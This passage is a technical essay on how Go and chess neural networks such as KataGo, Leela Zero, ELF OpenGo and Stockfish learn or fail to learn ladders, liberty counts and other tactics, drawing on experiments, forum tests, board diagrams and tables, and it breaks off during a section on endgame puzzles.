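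Wu first checked whether a network could judge ladders by training one to mark every group that a ladder would capture. The network learned this easily, and according to lightvector, three or four residual blocks were enough for ladders of up to about ten points. This is close to the theoretical limit, since a 5 by 5 convolution and four blocks reach exactly ten. Near the limit, the network's confidence in a working ladder fell from over 95 percent to about 70 percent. It was least sure when the deciding stone stood near the edge of the diagonal path, which is about six lines wide, and a path detector would also have trouble there.

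Wu then designed a block for detecting long ladders. It shifts each row of the board one step further than the row before, so that diagonals become columns, and takes a running average along each column that gives the most weight to the first stones. This means the network doesn't have to learn how to follow a diagonal. A network with this block, trained to mark doomed groups, gave decent answers for ladders that extended well beyond the reach of its convolutions.

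The next experiment added the same block to a network that predicted human moves, but the network did not learn ladders. Wu suspected that the training games were the cause, because good players mostly start ladders that work and run from ladders that don't. If the stones in a human game have begun to run, the ladder is almost certainly broken, so "keep running" is a good prediction even without information from the far corner. Such games contain very few examples of what happens when a player misjudges a ladder.

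The block still made the network slightly better at predicting moves, raising the average probability it gave to the human's move by a factor of about 1.015 at first and about 1.01 later. Wu could not work out what the network was using the block for. If a ladder block can improve move prediction without the network using it for ladders, then gains in general measures like this are poor evidence about ladders.

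Wu also trained a network of four or five blocks on both tasks together, predicting the next move and marking the doomed groups. It became good at short captures, including snapbacks, in which a player gives up a stone to capture several. It became good at long ladders only when Wu gave the marking task so much weight that move prediction suffered.

Supplying whether a ladder works as an input gave the best results. The network then handled most ladders well, but in some test positions it still failed to capture stones in a working ladder or to run from a broken one. In one example it preferred to run even though the input plane showed that the ladder worked. Wu again attributed these mistakes to a lack of examples, since professionals would not get into these positions. If so, self-play should help, because a program that runs from a working ladder loses the stones and probably the game.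 Wu was confident that a network trained by self-play with a ladder input would soon stop making these mistakes.

I find these experiments more informative than the KataGo ablation, although they rest on small networks and a handful of test positions. They suggest that networks fail to learn ladders mainly because of what they train on. The same kind of network that learned ladders when Wu trained it directly on them did not learn them from human moves, even with a block designed for ladders. This fits the later result of Ju and colleagues, whose convolutional network often misjudged ladders in human games although it could use information from the whole board. These results don't show whether a network can learn ladders through self-play without ladder inputs, and Wu thought the special block might make the inputs unnecessary there.

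### Misread ladders in a program with ladder planes

Wu found that networks with ladder planes never seemed to get common ladders wrong. One reason is that the planes give the network a fresh ladder result at every position in the search tree. Without them, search may have to follow the same chase to the end in dozens of variations, even if none of the moves in between affect the ladder.

But the planes can also make a program overlook good moves. Sometimes a player should chase stones in a *broken* ladder because the forcing moves help to kill another group on the far side of the board. The Korean professional Lee Sedol won a famous game this way. A network with ladder planes has learned that such chases are usually bad, so it gives them a low probability and the search explores them little. Wu says a program without the planes is better at finding these moves, but accepted this drawback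 because ordinary ladders are at least a hundred times more common.

KataGo can also make the opposite mistake of relying on a ladder that fails. *KataGo Ladder Blindness*, by sunshower, describes a game in which KataGo, playing Black against Leela Zero, headed for a variation with a ladder several moves later and detected too late that the ladder didn't work. A newer 40-block network, the highest-rated of its size at the time, still recommended the losing move after more than 500,000 playouts. The final 40-block network of KataGo's previous training run had no problem with the position.

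Wu looked at the example and called it a misreading of a deep ladder-breaker tactic, "not exactly a blind spot". The planes should spare the search most ladder reading, but they can miss such a tactic because the ladder reader tries only defensive moves that extend or capture. A real defender may first play a threatening move elsewhere that also puts a stone on the ladder's path. Until that stone is on the board, the planes correctly mark the ladder as working. The search has to find the threatening move itself, and if the policy network gives that move a tiny probability, even half a million playouts may go mostly to other lines.

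This position shows that a network can receive exact information about whether a ladder currently works and still misjudge a position that depends on one. A single position can't show that KataGo's later networks were worse at ladders in general, and the newer network may well have been better at most of them. Wu offered to see whether the position could go into KataGo's training data.

KataGo released its first official version with support for transformers on 29 July 2026 and began using them for self-play in late August. Its announcements describe these networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models and mention no change to the inputs. The convolutional networks just before them still took the four ladder planes and three liberty planes of 2020 as inputs, so the transformers presumably do too. If so, KataGo's current strength is not evidence that a network can do without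 ladder inputs, even though transformers are better suited to learning about distant stones.

### Liberty counts

Counting a small group's liberties is far easier than reading a ladder, but a large group may wind across half the board. To count its liberties, a network has to determine which stones belong together, pass information along the whole group, and avoid counting an empty point twice when it touches the group in two places. A comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* mentions positions in which Leela Zero can't detect that a large group is in atari or about to be, though a beginner could count the group's liberties.

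Leela Zero gets no liberty counts. Wu reported that with these counts as inputs, blind spots about liberty shortage "go away entirely", as far as Wu could tell, although a network may still misjudge a group for other reasons. The counts made no significant difference to ladders. Groups in a ladder are small, at least at the start, so the network can easily count their liberties, but it has trouble recognizing that a stone across a stretch of empty board can matter. The liberty and ladder planes therefore address different weaknesses, and KataGo's ablation can't separate their effects because it removed both together.

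Developers can also make counting easier for a network without supplying the count. In GoNN, lightvector added a layer that shares information among all the stones of a connected group. In test positions, the network became better at saving large groups whose survival depended on a distant point and at races in which two groups try to capture each other. But it predicted human moves slightly worse and won only 292 of 600 games against the old network. Filters that sample points two or three lines apart also fixed a 5-block network's mistakes in many such positions, without noticeably changing its move prediction.

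A network can therefore get much better at a tactic while its playing strength and accuracy hardly change. The reverse also holds, as the special ladder block showed. So I am sceptical that comparing ratings, including those of Master and AlphaGo Zero, can settle whether networks learn tactics.

KataGo's input planes mark groups with one, two or three liberties, so the network has to count liberties itself to distinguish a group with four from a group with twelve. These planes don't prevent every mistake about large groups. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that opponents can still defeat KataGo with cyclic groups and that the attack also works against a transformer.

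### Hand-written knowledge in chess

Chess programmers went further than Go programmers in replacing hand-written knowledge. The open-source program Stockfish used to evaluate positions with a long formula whose terms included material, pawn structure, piece mobility, king safety, passed pawns and threats against pieces. In September 2020, Stockfish 12 added a small neural network called an NNUE, or "efficiently updatable neural network". A chess move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can adjust the first layer's sums instead of recomputing them. This makes the network fast enough to run millions of times per second on an ordinary processor.

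For a while, Stockfish kept its old hand-coded evaluation formula for lopsided positions, where speed mattered more than precision. The developers deleted it in July 2023, and the program lost only about 2 Elo.

The tests behind these 2 points and KataGo's 161 differ too much to show whether networks pick up chess knowledge more easily than Go knowledge. Wu removed inputs from a network and retrained it from scratch. The Stockfish developers removed a fallback that the program rarely used any more, and the network it supplemented had already been trained. The first Stockfish networks had also learned from evaluations that the old formula helped to produce, so some of the hand-written knowledge remained in the weights.

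Some hand-coded chess knowledge has since returned to Stockfish as an input. Version 18 gives the network "Threat Inputs", which help it identify threatened pieces. These are closer to KataGo's liberty planes than to its ladder planes, because ordinary code can find an attacked piece without playing out any moves. The developers credit the threat inputs with more accurate evaluations. Version 18 is up to 46 Elo stronger than version 17, but the release also improved the search, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of the inputs any better than KataGo's ablation does.

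*Sable*, a much smaller chess program, is an example of how much the choice of inputs can matter. Its network is about 30 kilobytes and learned from the engine's own search. With the standard 768 inputs, one for each combination of piece, colour and square, it played 165 Elo worse than the hand-written evaluation it was meant to replace. The developer tried hidden layers of 16 to 128 neurons and concluded that size was not the problem. The released network has 934 inputs, and the engine uses no hand-written evaluation terms alongside it. Stockfish can learn more from plain piece positions because its networks are far larger and train on far more data, over 100 billion positions in the current version.

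This does not mean that Stockfish's network has learned tactics. *Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022) describes tactics as the part of chess that a player handles by searching through moves and replies, and strategy as the part that a player can judge without much calculation. Its example is the Greek gift, an attack in which White gives up a bishop to draw out the black king. Before the sacrifice, material is equal and White seems to have at most a small advantage. A search of the replies shows that White either gives checkmate or wins material. The resulting positions are easy to evaluate, so even a crude evaluation is enough once the search reaches them.

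On the best hardware, Stockfish searches more than 500 million positions per second, so it will play a sacrifice that wins in five moves even if its network misses it. Removing Stockfish's hand-written evaluation terms showed that a network can replace a formula within such a search, where neither has to detect most tactics in advance. Go programs can't rely on search as much, because they evaluate far fewer positions and ladders are long.

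Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program in the style of AlphaZero, is closer to the Go programs, with a large network and a much slower search. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that a transformer added more than 100 Elo to the program. Leela Chess Zero has also beaten Stockfish in tournaments, so a better network can evidently make up for searching far fewer positions. But it still searches before it moves, so the tournament results don't show which tactics its network would find in a single pass.

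## How ladder skill develops during self-play training

AlphaGo Zero had no ladder inputs, so it had to learn ladders from its own games. Silver and colleagues list what the program discovered after starting from random moves, including openings, life and death, ko, capturing races, influence and territory. They were surprised that it understood ladders only "much later in training", although ladders are among the first things people learn about Go.

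"Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge" reports that AlphaGo Zero came to understand ladders only late in training, but gives no measurement to support this. It does give the hour at which five well-known corner sequences first appeared in self-play, and it charts how often the program played them. In sample games, the program went greedily for captures after three hours, like a beginner, and handled life and death, influence and territory after 19. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. Ladders could have come at hour 25 or hour 60 of the 72-hour run. Without test positions, it is also impossible to tell whether the network had learned to judge ladders or the search had become good enough at following them.

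Comparing the program with beginners is a little unfair, because a beginner usually has a teacher who shows the zigzag and points out the stone that breaks it. Facebook AI notes that its program had no stronger player to advise it, and that the result of a game doesn't show which moves decided it. The program learned ladders late compared with its other skills, which is more telling than the comparison with beginners.

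Early in training, AlphaGo Zero occasionally played ladders out across the whole board, even when it had a sophisticated understanding of the rest of the game. The fully trained program read all meaningful ladders correctly in the games DeepMind's team analysed. But the program used search to choose the moves in those games, so it may have avoided ladders it would have misjudged.

### ELF OpenGo's mistake rate

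For *ELF OpenGo*, Facebook's researchers trained a 20-block, 256-channel network from random weights and measured its ladder skill throughout the run. They used the AlphaZero method, a variant of AlphaGo Zero's in which each new network replaces the old one without first having to beat it. Running on 2,000 graphics processors, the program played about 20 million games against itself in 16 days, with 1,600 playouts per move. It reached superhuman strength after nine days.

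The test positions came from games played by a prototype that the team had trained in April 2018. The prototype had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, and it also played on an online server for Go programs. The team collected 100 of its games that contained ladders and took the decisive position from each. Rotating and reflecting these gave eight versions of each position, or 800 in all. The team then tested networks from all stages of the new run on these positions, with 1,600 and with 6,400 playouts a move, and recorded how often the program made a mistake.

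The mistake rate fluctuated considerably throughout the run. It generally fell while the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, stayed the same. The team cut the learning rate tenfold after 500,000 training steps and again after 1,000,000, and both times ladder play got worse before it recovered. The program made fewer mistakes with 6,400 playouts than with 1,600, but it still made some late in training. Other skills settled much sooner. How often the program matched professional players' moves levelled off at about 46 percent after 125,000 steps, a twelfth of the way through the run.

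The decline in ladder play after the cuts is surprising, because smaller adjustments normally let a network settle. The team stopped and restarted the training system at each cut, which may have caused the decline. The system draws its positions from a store of up to 500,000 recent games but can begin training once the store holds about 10,000. If the restarts emptied the store, the network trained for a while on a small sample that contained few ladders. The program's results against fixed opponents also varied considerably during the run, so some of the fluctuation in ladder play may not be specific to ladders.

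The 100 games are not a fair sample of ladders. The team describes the positions as difficult, and they reflect the prototype's style of play. The prototype and the new network learned by closely related methods, so they may well share weaknesses. If so, the test overrepresents ladders that such programs enter by mistake. It is therefore better evidence of how ladder skill changed during training than of how often the program misplays ladders in ordinary games.

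The eightfold copying doesn't make the sample much larger either, because the copies contain no new ladders. If the true mistake rate were 20 percent, a test on 100 independent positions would measure it to within about 8 percentage points, compared with about 3 for a test on 800 independent positions.

### Whether the network memorised cases

The team suspected that its network had memorised specific situations because convolution is poorly suited to ladders, but the mistake rate alone can't confirm this. To tell whether the network had memorised situations or learned to detect a ladder's path, the team would have had to sort the positions by ladder length, or construct new ones that differed only in length.

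The rotated copies can also show whether a network reads ladders equally well in every direction. Convolution doesn't transfer a pattern learned in one diagonal direction to another, so a network that has memorized only some ladder patterns might judge a ladder correctly when it runs to the upper right but misjudge the same ladder when it runs to the lower left. Averaging the results over all eight versions hides such differences.

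Even if mistakes did increase with ladder length, the limits of the search, and not only memorisation, could be the cause. During self-play, the search can read short ladders before it can read long ones. If the policy network gives each ladder move a 90 percent probability, the playout counts worked out earlier imply that a search with 1,600 playouts could correct the network on a 30-move ladder but not on a 60-move one. As the network's probabilities became sharper, the search would be able to read longer ladders. Facebook AI's guess that each extra length takes extra training fits both explanations equally well.

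A better test would be whether learning ladders of one length makes the next length easier to learn. If a network that has mastered 20-move ladders needs just as many examples to master 30-move ladders, it has probably learned separate cases. Facebook AI released the 20 million games and 1,500 intermediate networks, so researchers could count the ladders of each length in the games and check when the raw networks began to judge them correctly.

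AlphaGo Zero's ladder play is weak evidence against the team's explanation. Its network was also convolutional and had very similar building blocks, so if the finished program did read ladders reliably, convolution can't make that impossible.

### Two players with the same blind spot

A program can become strong without learning how ladders work. *How LZ reads out ladders* describes a Leela Zero network, trained on about 1.5 million self-play games, that could challenge dan-level amateurs but hadn't learned how ladders work. ELF OpenGo's prototype showed ladder weaknesses in its games against professionals, and its estimated chance of winning sometimes dropped suddenly, but the professionals couldn't keep their advantage. If strong humans can't exploit the weakness, a copy of the program with the same weakness is even less likely to exploit it in self-play.

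When Go programmers discussed Silver and Hassabis's announcement on a mailing list, one contributor suggested a reason for the delay in learning ladders. Understanding ladders may matter little, the contributor argued, if the opponent doesn't understand them either, because the outcome of every decisive ladder is then practically random.

This explanation accounts only for keeping whichever network wins more games, but AlphaGo Zero's training also fits the value network to the results. Suppose that a ladder decides the game and the value network can't predict the winner. Its forecast v is 0 and the winner z is +1 or −1, so the squared error is 1 every time. A network that took the ladder breaker into account could bring the error close to 0, because the stones on the board predict the result even though it seems random to the players. So if the players finish the ladder, learning to read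 it could greatly reduce the value network's error.

In the forum thread *Leela Zero Stuck*, Bill Spight suggests that neither copy of the program can tell whether a ladder works, so they never play it out and never learn. Another poster, kwhyte, expects a network to first learn to treat all unclear ladders as working, because running from a working ladder is a much worse mistake than chasing stones in a broken one. Defenders would then stop running, and the games would no longer show which ladders were broken.

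A counterargument in the same thread is that a losing player has good reason to gamble on a ladder without reading it out, so some ladders should still reach the end. AlphaGo Zero played ladders across the whole board early on, so a complete lack of examples can't have caused the delay, at least in that program.

A shared blind spot could still make learning unstable. A poster in *Deep learning and ladder blindness* recalls that Leela Zero's preference for ladders went back and forth for a time, probably depending on whether the latest network had trained on more ladder wins or more losses. A network that can't tell working ladders from broken ones can only learn whether ladders are good on average, and that average changes with the latest games. This could also explain part of the fluctuation in ELF OpenGo's mistake rate.

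The same poster describes three ways a network might deal with ladders. It could predict the results, avoid ladders, or give the first move of every ladder a high probability and leave the rest to the search. The third would work well for ladders on the current board but badly for ladders that first arise deep in the search, where few playouts are left to check them. It also conflicts with the training target, because when the search finds that a ladder is broken, training lowers the probability of starting it. ELF OpenGo's test used search throughout, so a network that proposes every ladder could score well on it without being able to predict whether any of them works.

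### Partial understanding and the role of search

The mailing-list contributor also points out that ladders are not local and are hard to learn step by step, whereas in life and death a network can start with small groups and move on to harder cases. Short ladders are easy, however, and small networks in Wu's GoNN experiments learned them quickly when trained to mark the doomed stones.

Learning short ladders may help little with long ones. In the opening, most stones are near the corners, so a ladder from one corner toward the opposite one usually crosses an empty centre, and the stones that decide it are near the far end. A network that checks only the first two-thirds of the path gets the same answer whether or not there is a breaker, so it gains almost nothing until it can check nearly all of it. Early searches have a similar problem, because following half of a ladder doesn't show how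 it ends.

If the search has to discover ladder results before the network can learn them, the full program should become good at ladders before the raw network does. Nobody measured this for AlphaGo Zero, but *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) measured something similar in Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling cells, each trying to connect two opposite edges of the board. The researchers tested an AlphaZero-style program for a 9 by 9 board at 21 points in its training. For each of several concepts, they built 100 positions in which the program would win only if it used the concept correctly.

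The program with search began to pass these tests before the policy network did, and both improved before probes could read the concepts reliably from the network's activations. Lovering and colleagues conclude that search finds the concepts and the network learns them later. They also found no obvious tendency for simple concepts to develop before complex ones. The network had to learn which cells are neighbours because its layers were not convolutional, and even this developed at about the same time as the rest.

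These tests depended on a few forced replies, which a search can easily follow to the end. A whole-board Go ladder is much longer, so the search would probably take longer to find the result and the network would start learning it later. Hex also has ladders, in which the players push each other along an edge, and the study included two related concepts. But the probes could detect these concepts almost from the start, perhaps because they occur only along the edges and have few possible arrangements, so their timing is weak evidence of when the program learned ladders.

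In *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a Go program without using search during training. Its convolutional network had 19 residual blocks and trained on seven graphics cards for five months. The network's only inputs were the stones, the point forbidden by ko, and whose turn it was. It learned to predict the eventual reward for each legal move, and in self-play the program chose moves at random, with better moves more probable. The raw network reached 5 dan on an online server.

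Liu and Wang report that the program learned life and death, ko, territory and influence, but they don't mention ladders. The program could learn a ladder's result only from the moves that it and its opponent actually played. It drew those moves at random, so the chance of completing a long chase was the product of the individual moves' probabilities. It would be worth testing whether its network judges long ladders well. If it does, search is not necessary for learning them, though it may help.

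### When good play makes examples rare

As a program improves, it should play fewer ladders to the end, so it would lack examples of them, as Wu suspected of human games. Search doesn't make up for this, because AlphaGo Zero and ELF OpenGo trained only on positions that came up in their games. If the search follows a ladder for 40 moves and rejects it, the network learns that the first move was bad but doesn't train on the 40 positions the search examined to reach that conclusion.

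Resignation can remove further examples of ladders from the training games. ELF OpenGo resigned games that it considered lost, with a threshold meant to keep mistaken resignations to 5 percent. A player who expected to lose the game through a ladder might therefore resign before the ladder was over. Early in training, the team saw a related problem that didn't involve ladders. The network overestimated White's chances, so Black resigned too early, and the stored games lost the variety that would have corrected the mistake. The team solved this by training on equal numbers of games won by Black and by White.

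Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, provide evidence from simpler games that a position's rarity affects how well a network learns to evaluate it. They ranked positions from games played by AlphaZero-style programs by how often they occurred. In Connect Four and Pentago, the thousandth most common position came up roughly six to ten times as often as the ten-thousandth. In Connect Four, the value network became less accurate as positions got rarer, even though a conventional solver needed far less time to solve the rare ones.

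So a network can do worse on positions that are easier to solve, if it has seen them less often. Neumann and Gros also cite a study in which chess transformers solved more puzzles after training on evenly sampled positions than after training on positions sampled by how often they occur in human games. Ladders resemble the easier positions in that a short program can read them exactly. But Neumann and Gros counted exact board positions and used small networks without convolution. A convolutional network can combine what it learns from thousands of different positions in which stones run along the same diagonal, so ladders need not be as hard to learn as any single rare position.

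Research on chess also suggests that usefulness and frequency affect when a network learns something. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) used probes to trace when human concepts emerged in the network during self-play training, including the bishop pair (the advantage of still having both bishops). According to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), this concept was clearest in the network only very late in training. A plausible reason is that the bishop pair is a small advantage, which matters only once both players have stopped making larger mistakes. Difficulty can't be the reason, because counting bishops is easy.

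The rules for moving chess pieces are at the other extreme, since they matter in every position. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) followed a transformer as it learned to choose moves. The transformer first learned to move its own pieces, then to find one legal move, and then to identify every legal move. At each of the last two stages, it succeeded on familiar kinds of position before unfamiliar ones. Most of this happened early in training.

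### A week of training on one problem

If missing examples are the obstacle, supplying them should help without any change to the network. KataGo's developers tried this in 2019 with problem 120 in the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713. Many players consider it the hardest Go problem ever composed. It combines unusual shapes with races between huge groups, and an early choice can have effects 100 moves later, though it is not a ladder problem. Earlier programs, including KataGo, had missed many of the key moves.

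Jane Street, the trading firm that supported the project, wrote on its blog that the developers trained KataGo's strongest network for another week on 28 graphics processors. The main change was where the self-play games began. About 30 percent were ordinary games, which kept the program good at normal play. About 12 percent started from the problem, and the remaining 58 percent started from positions further along in human solutions or in KataGo's own preferred lines. The developers didn't tell the program which moves human analysts thought best.

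During the week, KataGo kept rediscovering moves known to human analysts, and its evaluations of them kept changing. It found the *guzumi*, one of the strangest moves in what analysts believe is the correct solution, only in the last few days. By the end, it could distinguish positions in which a single liberty decided a major fight. It also suggested three new moves. Black wins by three points in the best human solution, but KataGo predicted that with these moves White would win by one or two.

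KataGo's understanding of the problem was still incomplete. Its estimates were far off in some lines, and in others it needed tens of thousands of playouts to settle on what seemed to be the right move. The developers also changed a few other settings and did only one run, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the starting positions. But the network had the same structure and inputs as before, so neither can have kept KataGo from understanding the problem.

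This supports the view that programs misjudge some situations because their games rarely contain them. It isn't evidence against memorisation, because a week of training mostly on one problem could also lead a program to memorise it. Jane Street left open whether there is a more efficient way to make a program good at such problems than training on each one separately. The corresponding experiment for ladders would start many games from half-played ladders of certain lengths, then test the raw network on lengths left out of those starting positions.

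Developers already have ways to choose such starting positions. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) describes how KataGo starts some ordinary training games from slightly modified positions from earlier games. Another method, Go-Exploit, starts games from stored positions, which one version takes from the search tree. This version seems well suited to ladders, because the search often begins a chase that the players would never choose in a real game. Starting games partway through such a chase would give the network the positions it otherwise misses, together with the result.

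## Tests of trained networks on chosen positions

Training curves show when a program's ladder play improves, but not how a particular network judges a particular ladder. Testing that requires a position with a known answer and the network's output for it, ideally before any search. In March 2020, a 3-dan amateur who posts as xela tested seven Leela Zero networks this way in the thread *How LZ reads out ladders*. The tests used a modified version of the program that recorded each move's probability, value and number of playouts.

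### Seven networks and two ladders

In both of xela's positions, White (O) can chase the black stone (X) at F4 by playing G4. The ladder then runs towards the upper right. This is the position in which it is broken:

```
19 . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
18 . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
17 . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . X . .
16 . . . O . . . . . . . . . . . X . . .
15 . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
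14 . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
13 . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
12 . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
11 . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
10 . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
9  . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
8  . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
7  . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
6  . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
5  . . X O O . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
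4  . . X X O X . . . . . . . . . O . . .
3  . . . O X O . . . . . . . . . . . . .
2  . . . X X O . . . . . . . . . . . . .
1  . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
   A B C D E F G H J K L M N O P Q R S T
```

The running stones would reach Q15 and connect to the black stone at Q16. In the second position, the upper right corner has white stones at P17 and R16 instead of the two black ones, so the ladder works. White should therefore play G4 in the second position but not in the first. If White plays G4, Black should run to F5 only when the ladder is broken. xela gave each network 2,000 playouts on each of these four tests.

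With the working ladder, every network except the earliest, the 5-block network 45, chose correctly for both sides. As White, network 45 preferred C3, which lets the stone at F4 escape in exchange for the corner. When its search followed the ladder, it often gave atari from the wrong side. More search didn't help much. After a million playouts, about 968,000 had gone to C3 and fewer than 14,000 to G4. As Black, it tried to escape the ladder and would have lost the stones.

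The broken ladder gave a stranger result. The table shows the probability each network assigned to G4 before search, and what happened to G4 during the search when the move was a mistake.

| Network | Blocks | Probability of G4, ladder works | Probability of G4, ladder broken | Playouts on G4, ladder broken | Move chosen, ladder broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 28% | 29% | 239 | C3 |
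| 57 | 5 | 54% | 57% | 494 | C3 |
| 91 | 6 | 53% | 54% | 494 | C6 |
| 116 | 10 | 50% | 47% | 1,852 | G4 (wrong) |
| 157 | 15 | 88% | 93% | 1,983 | G4 (wrong) |
| 173 | 20 | 78% | 82% | 1,943 | G4 (wrong) |
| 258 | 40 | 97% | 3% | 4 | H3 |

The three smallest networks got the answer right, the three mid-sized ones got it wrong, and the 40-block network rejected G4 after barely searching it. According to xela's summary, the three that got it wrong also had trouble with the broken ladder from Black's side.

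But the two probability columns show that the small networks did not have an ability that the middle ones lacked. None of the six smaller networks changed the probability of G4 by more than five percentage points between the two positions, and most of the changes were in the wrong direction. The raw policy networks proposed the ladder whether or not it worked. This is expected of the 5-block networks, since Q16 is 12 lines from G4 and their convolutions reach only 11. The 10-, 15- and 20-block networks did not use information from the whole board, although they could have.

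### Why the middle networks stopped reading

The small networks got the correct answers because of the search. They gave Black's escape at F5 a high probability (between 31 and 60 percent in the position where the ladder works), so their searches followed the chase a long way and reached a bad result for White. The later 5-block network needed a little over 500 playouts to find that C3 was better than G4.

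In the 10-block network's search, White's mistake mostly went unpunished because Black didn't try to escape. The network gave the escape at F5 only 6 percent, behind invasions of two other corners at 40 and 31 percent. The escape got 34 playouts in total, which followed the chase for 21 moves. By then the last running stone, at L9, was seven lines from the breaker, and Black needed about as many more extensions to reach Q16 as it had already played. The value network still gave White a 79 percent chance of winning in that position, and the search moved on to other moves. In xela's view, the policy had become sharp enough to discard unpromising moves quickly but hadn't learned to take the breaker into account.

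So the early networks did better on this test because their judgements were less certain. They could still badly misjudge the ladder itself. In one line from *How LZ reads out ladders*, the 6-block network's search followed the working ladder until White could capture the running stones on the next move. At that point, its value network gave Black a 69 percent chance of winning. After the capture, it gave White a 100 percent chance.

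A network could also pass the tests on the working ladder without understanding ladders, if it tended to treat them all as working. Uberdude, a 4-dan player in the thread, remembered that Leela Zero's networks from around number 157 had this bias, while ELF OpenGo tended to treat ladders as broken. A network with Leela Zero's bias would pass both tests on a working ladder and fail both on a broken one, as the three middle networks did.

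The bias also appeared after the chase had begun. Even networks that gave Black's first escape move a low probability often ranked continuing to run as the top choice once Black had started. xela explains that strong programs seldom run from a working ladder, so when a stone does start to run in self-play, continuing is usually correct. lightvector had suspected the same of human games.

### How much the 40-block result shows

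The change from 97 to 3 percent is the best evidence in the thread that a raw network can distinguish a working ladder from a broken one. xela took it to mean that the network can recognize the ladder's status without reading, "at least for this position", and wondered whether Leela Zero had only needed a bigger network.

The comparison can't separate the effects of size and training, because Leela Zero's networks grew as the project went on and each was trained on more games than the last. Networks 45 and 57 had the same number of blocks, but only the later one handled the working ladder, so training made a difference even without added blocks. If network 258 relied on an early ladder-breaker channel, as the 40-block network in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* did, the 20-block network was deep enough to do the same but may not have learned to.

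All the tests also use one starting shape and two boards. The boards differ in the ladder breaker and in the colour of the single stones in the other two corners, at D16 and Q4, so a network could tell the positions apart by any of these stones. The starting shape comes from a known opening, which a member of the forum found in professional games from 1941 and 2001. Because xela had added a stone for each side to remove a distracting forcing move, the networks are unlikely to have met the exact position, but they may well have met the general situation, in which a ladder runs from the lower left towards a black corner.

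Uberdude proposed moving the black stones in the upper right one line to the left at a time, until they no longer break the ladder, to see whether the network's output changes at that point and how sharply. If the network had only learned that a ladder towards a black corner is bad, its output wouldn't change when the stones stopped breaking the ladder.

If both black stones in this position move one line left, to P16 and Q17, the ladder still fails, but now because Black can capture the attacking stone at P15. After a second step, to O16 and P17, the stones no longer affect the chase and the ladder works. A network relying on the colour of the corner would reject G4 in all three cases. A detector that looks only for defending stones directly in the ladder's path would accept G4 after the first step, which is too soon. Only a network that takes captures into account, by simulation or by a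 learned exception, would switch to accepting G4 at the second step.

xela liked the idea and promised to try it after writing up the existing tests. *How LZ reads out ladders* ends on 5 March 2020, after twelve posts, with the table for the broken ladder and no result from moving the stones. Nobody seems to have published one for these networks since. The nearest later test, in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, varied the breaker's position across 50 pairs of boards, but it reports the average effect of having a breaker at all, not how the answer changes as the stone leaves the path.

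### A breaker in an unusual place

Another forum member, ez4u, nearly repeated Uberdude's test by accident, using a later Leela Zero network, number 266, and the position with the working ladder. After White's G4, ez4u had Black play P15, which breaks the ladder by occupying a point on the line of White's future attacking stones. White then has to respond to the threat from F4. The search at first alternated between capturing F4 and answering P15 nearby at Q14. After about 100,000 playouts it chose Q14, which leaves the ladder broken.

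ez4u let the search run to 1.3 million playouts. Only three of them tried Black's escape at F5 after White's Q14. When ez4u put the escape on the board, the program found the problem, and White's estimated chances were falling within 2,000 playouts. A 15-block KataGo network handled the same position in 252 playouts, but KataGo's ladder planes told it that the ladder no longer worked.

This position has the same ladder that network 258 had seemed to judge without playing it out, with the breaker in an unusual place between white stones. Network 266 still treated the escape as hopeless. This result fits a network that has learned common arrangements better than it fits one that simulates the chase. It might also fit a network that detects stones along the ladder's path, because White's stone at Q14 is also on the path, next to the breaker, and could mask it. The test covers one position and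 a different network, so it gives some reason to doubt network 258's apparent ability but supports little beyond that.

More search doesn't reliably fix such a case, because the network's probability for a move never changes on repeated visits, as *Exploring LZ's search algorithm* points out. With Wu's settings, which differ somewhat from Leela Zero's, the search would take about 35,000 playouts to try a move with a probability of 0.1 percent.

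A program can also overlook a move outside the ladder that makes the ladder work. In February 2020, xela, in *Interesting ladder position accidentally found by Uberdude*, examined a game in which White could start a broken ladder in the centre. White's best idea was to play two steps of it and then cut at G2 in the corner, which makes a local threat and also makes the ladder work. Playing out the whole ladder first would have lost White far too much, and cutting immediately would have let Black give up the ladder with little loss. A 20-block KataGo network gave G2 less than 0.1 percent and first examined it after about 15,000 playouts, but then assessed it correctly. Leela Zero's network 258 took about 10,000 playouts.

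Both programs' networks may have evaluated that ladder correctly, but they failed to suggest a move that would change its result. The failure resembles the one sunshower reported with a deep ladder-breaker tactic.

### Endgame puzzles with exact solutions

Forum tests depend on a strong player to choose positions and decide what is right. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, used a solver instead. Late in a game of Go, most of the board is settled, and the small fights that remain don't affect each other. The solver works out each fight separately and combines the results, so it can prove the best play in puzzles with solutions longer than 60 moves. Husna and Müller started from 22 puzzles in a mathematical book on endgames. In each, White moves first and wins by half a point if White makes no mistake.

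The tests used two KataGo networks, a weak one with 6 blocks and a strong one with 18, each with and without a search of 100 playouts. The test positions were the original puzzles, versions of them with clearer borders between the fights, 126 positions from perfectly played games that began with nine of the puzzles, and 371 simplified versions of another puzzle. The table gives the share of positions in which the program played a wrong move, averaged over five runs.

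| Positions | Weak network alone | Weak, 100 playouts | Strong network alone | Strong, 100 playouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 original puzzles | 60.0% | 56.4% | 41.8% | 26.4% |
| 22 modified puzzles | 64.5% | 59.1% | 38.2% | 22.7% |
| 126 from perfect games | 21.6% | 16.0% | 5.7% | 1.7% |
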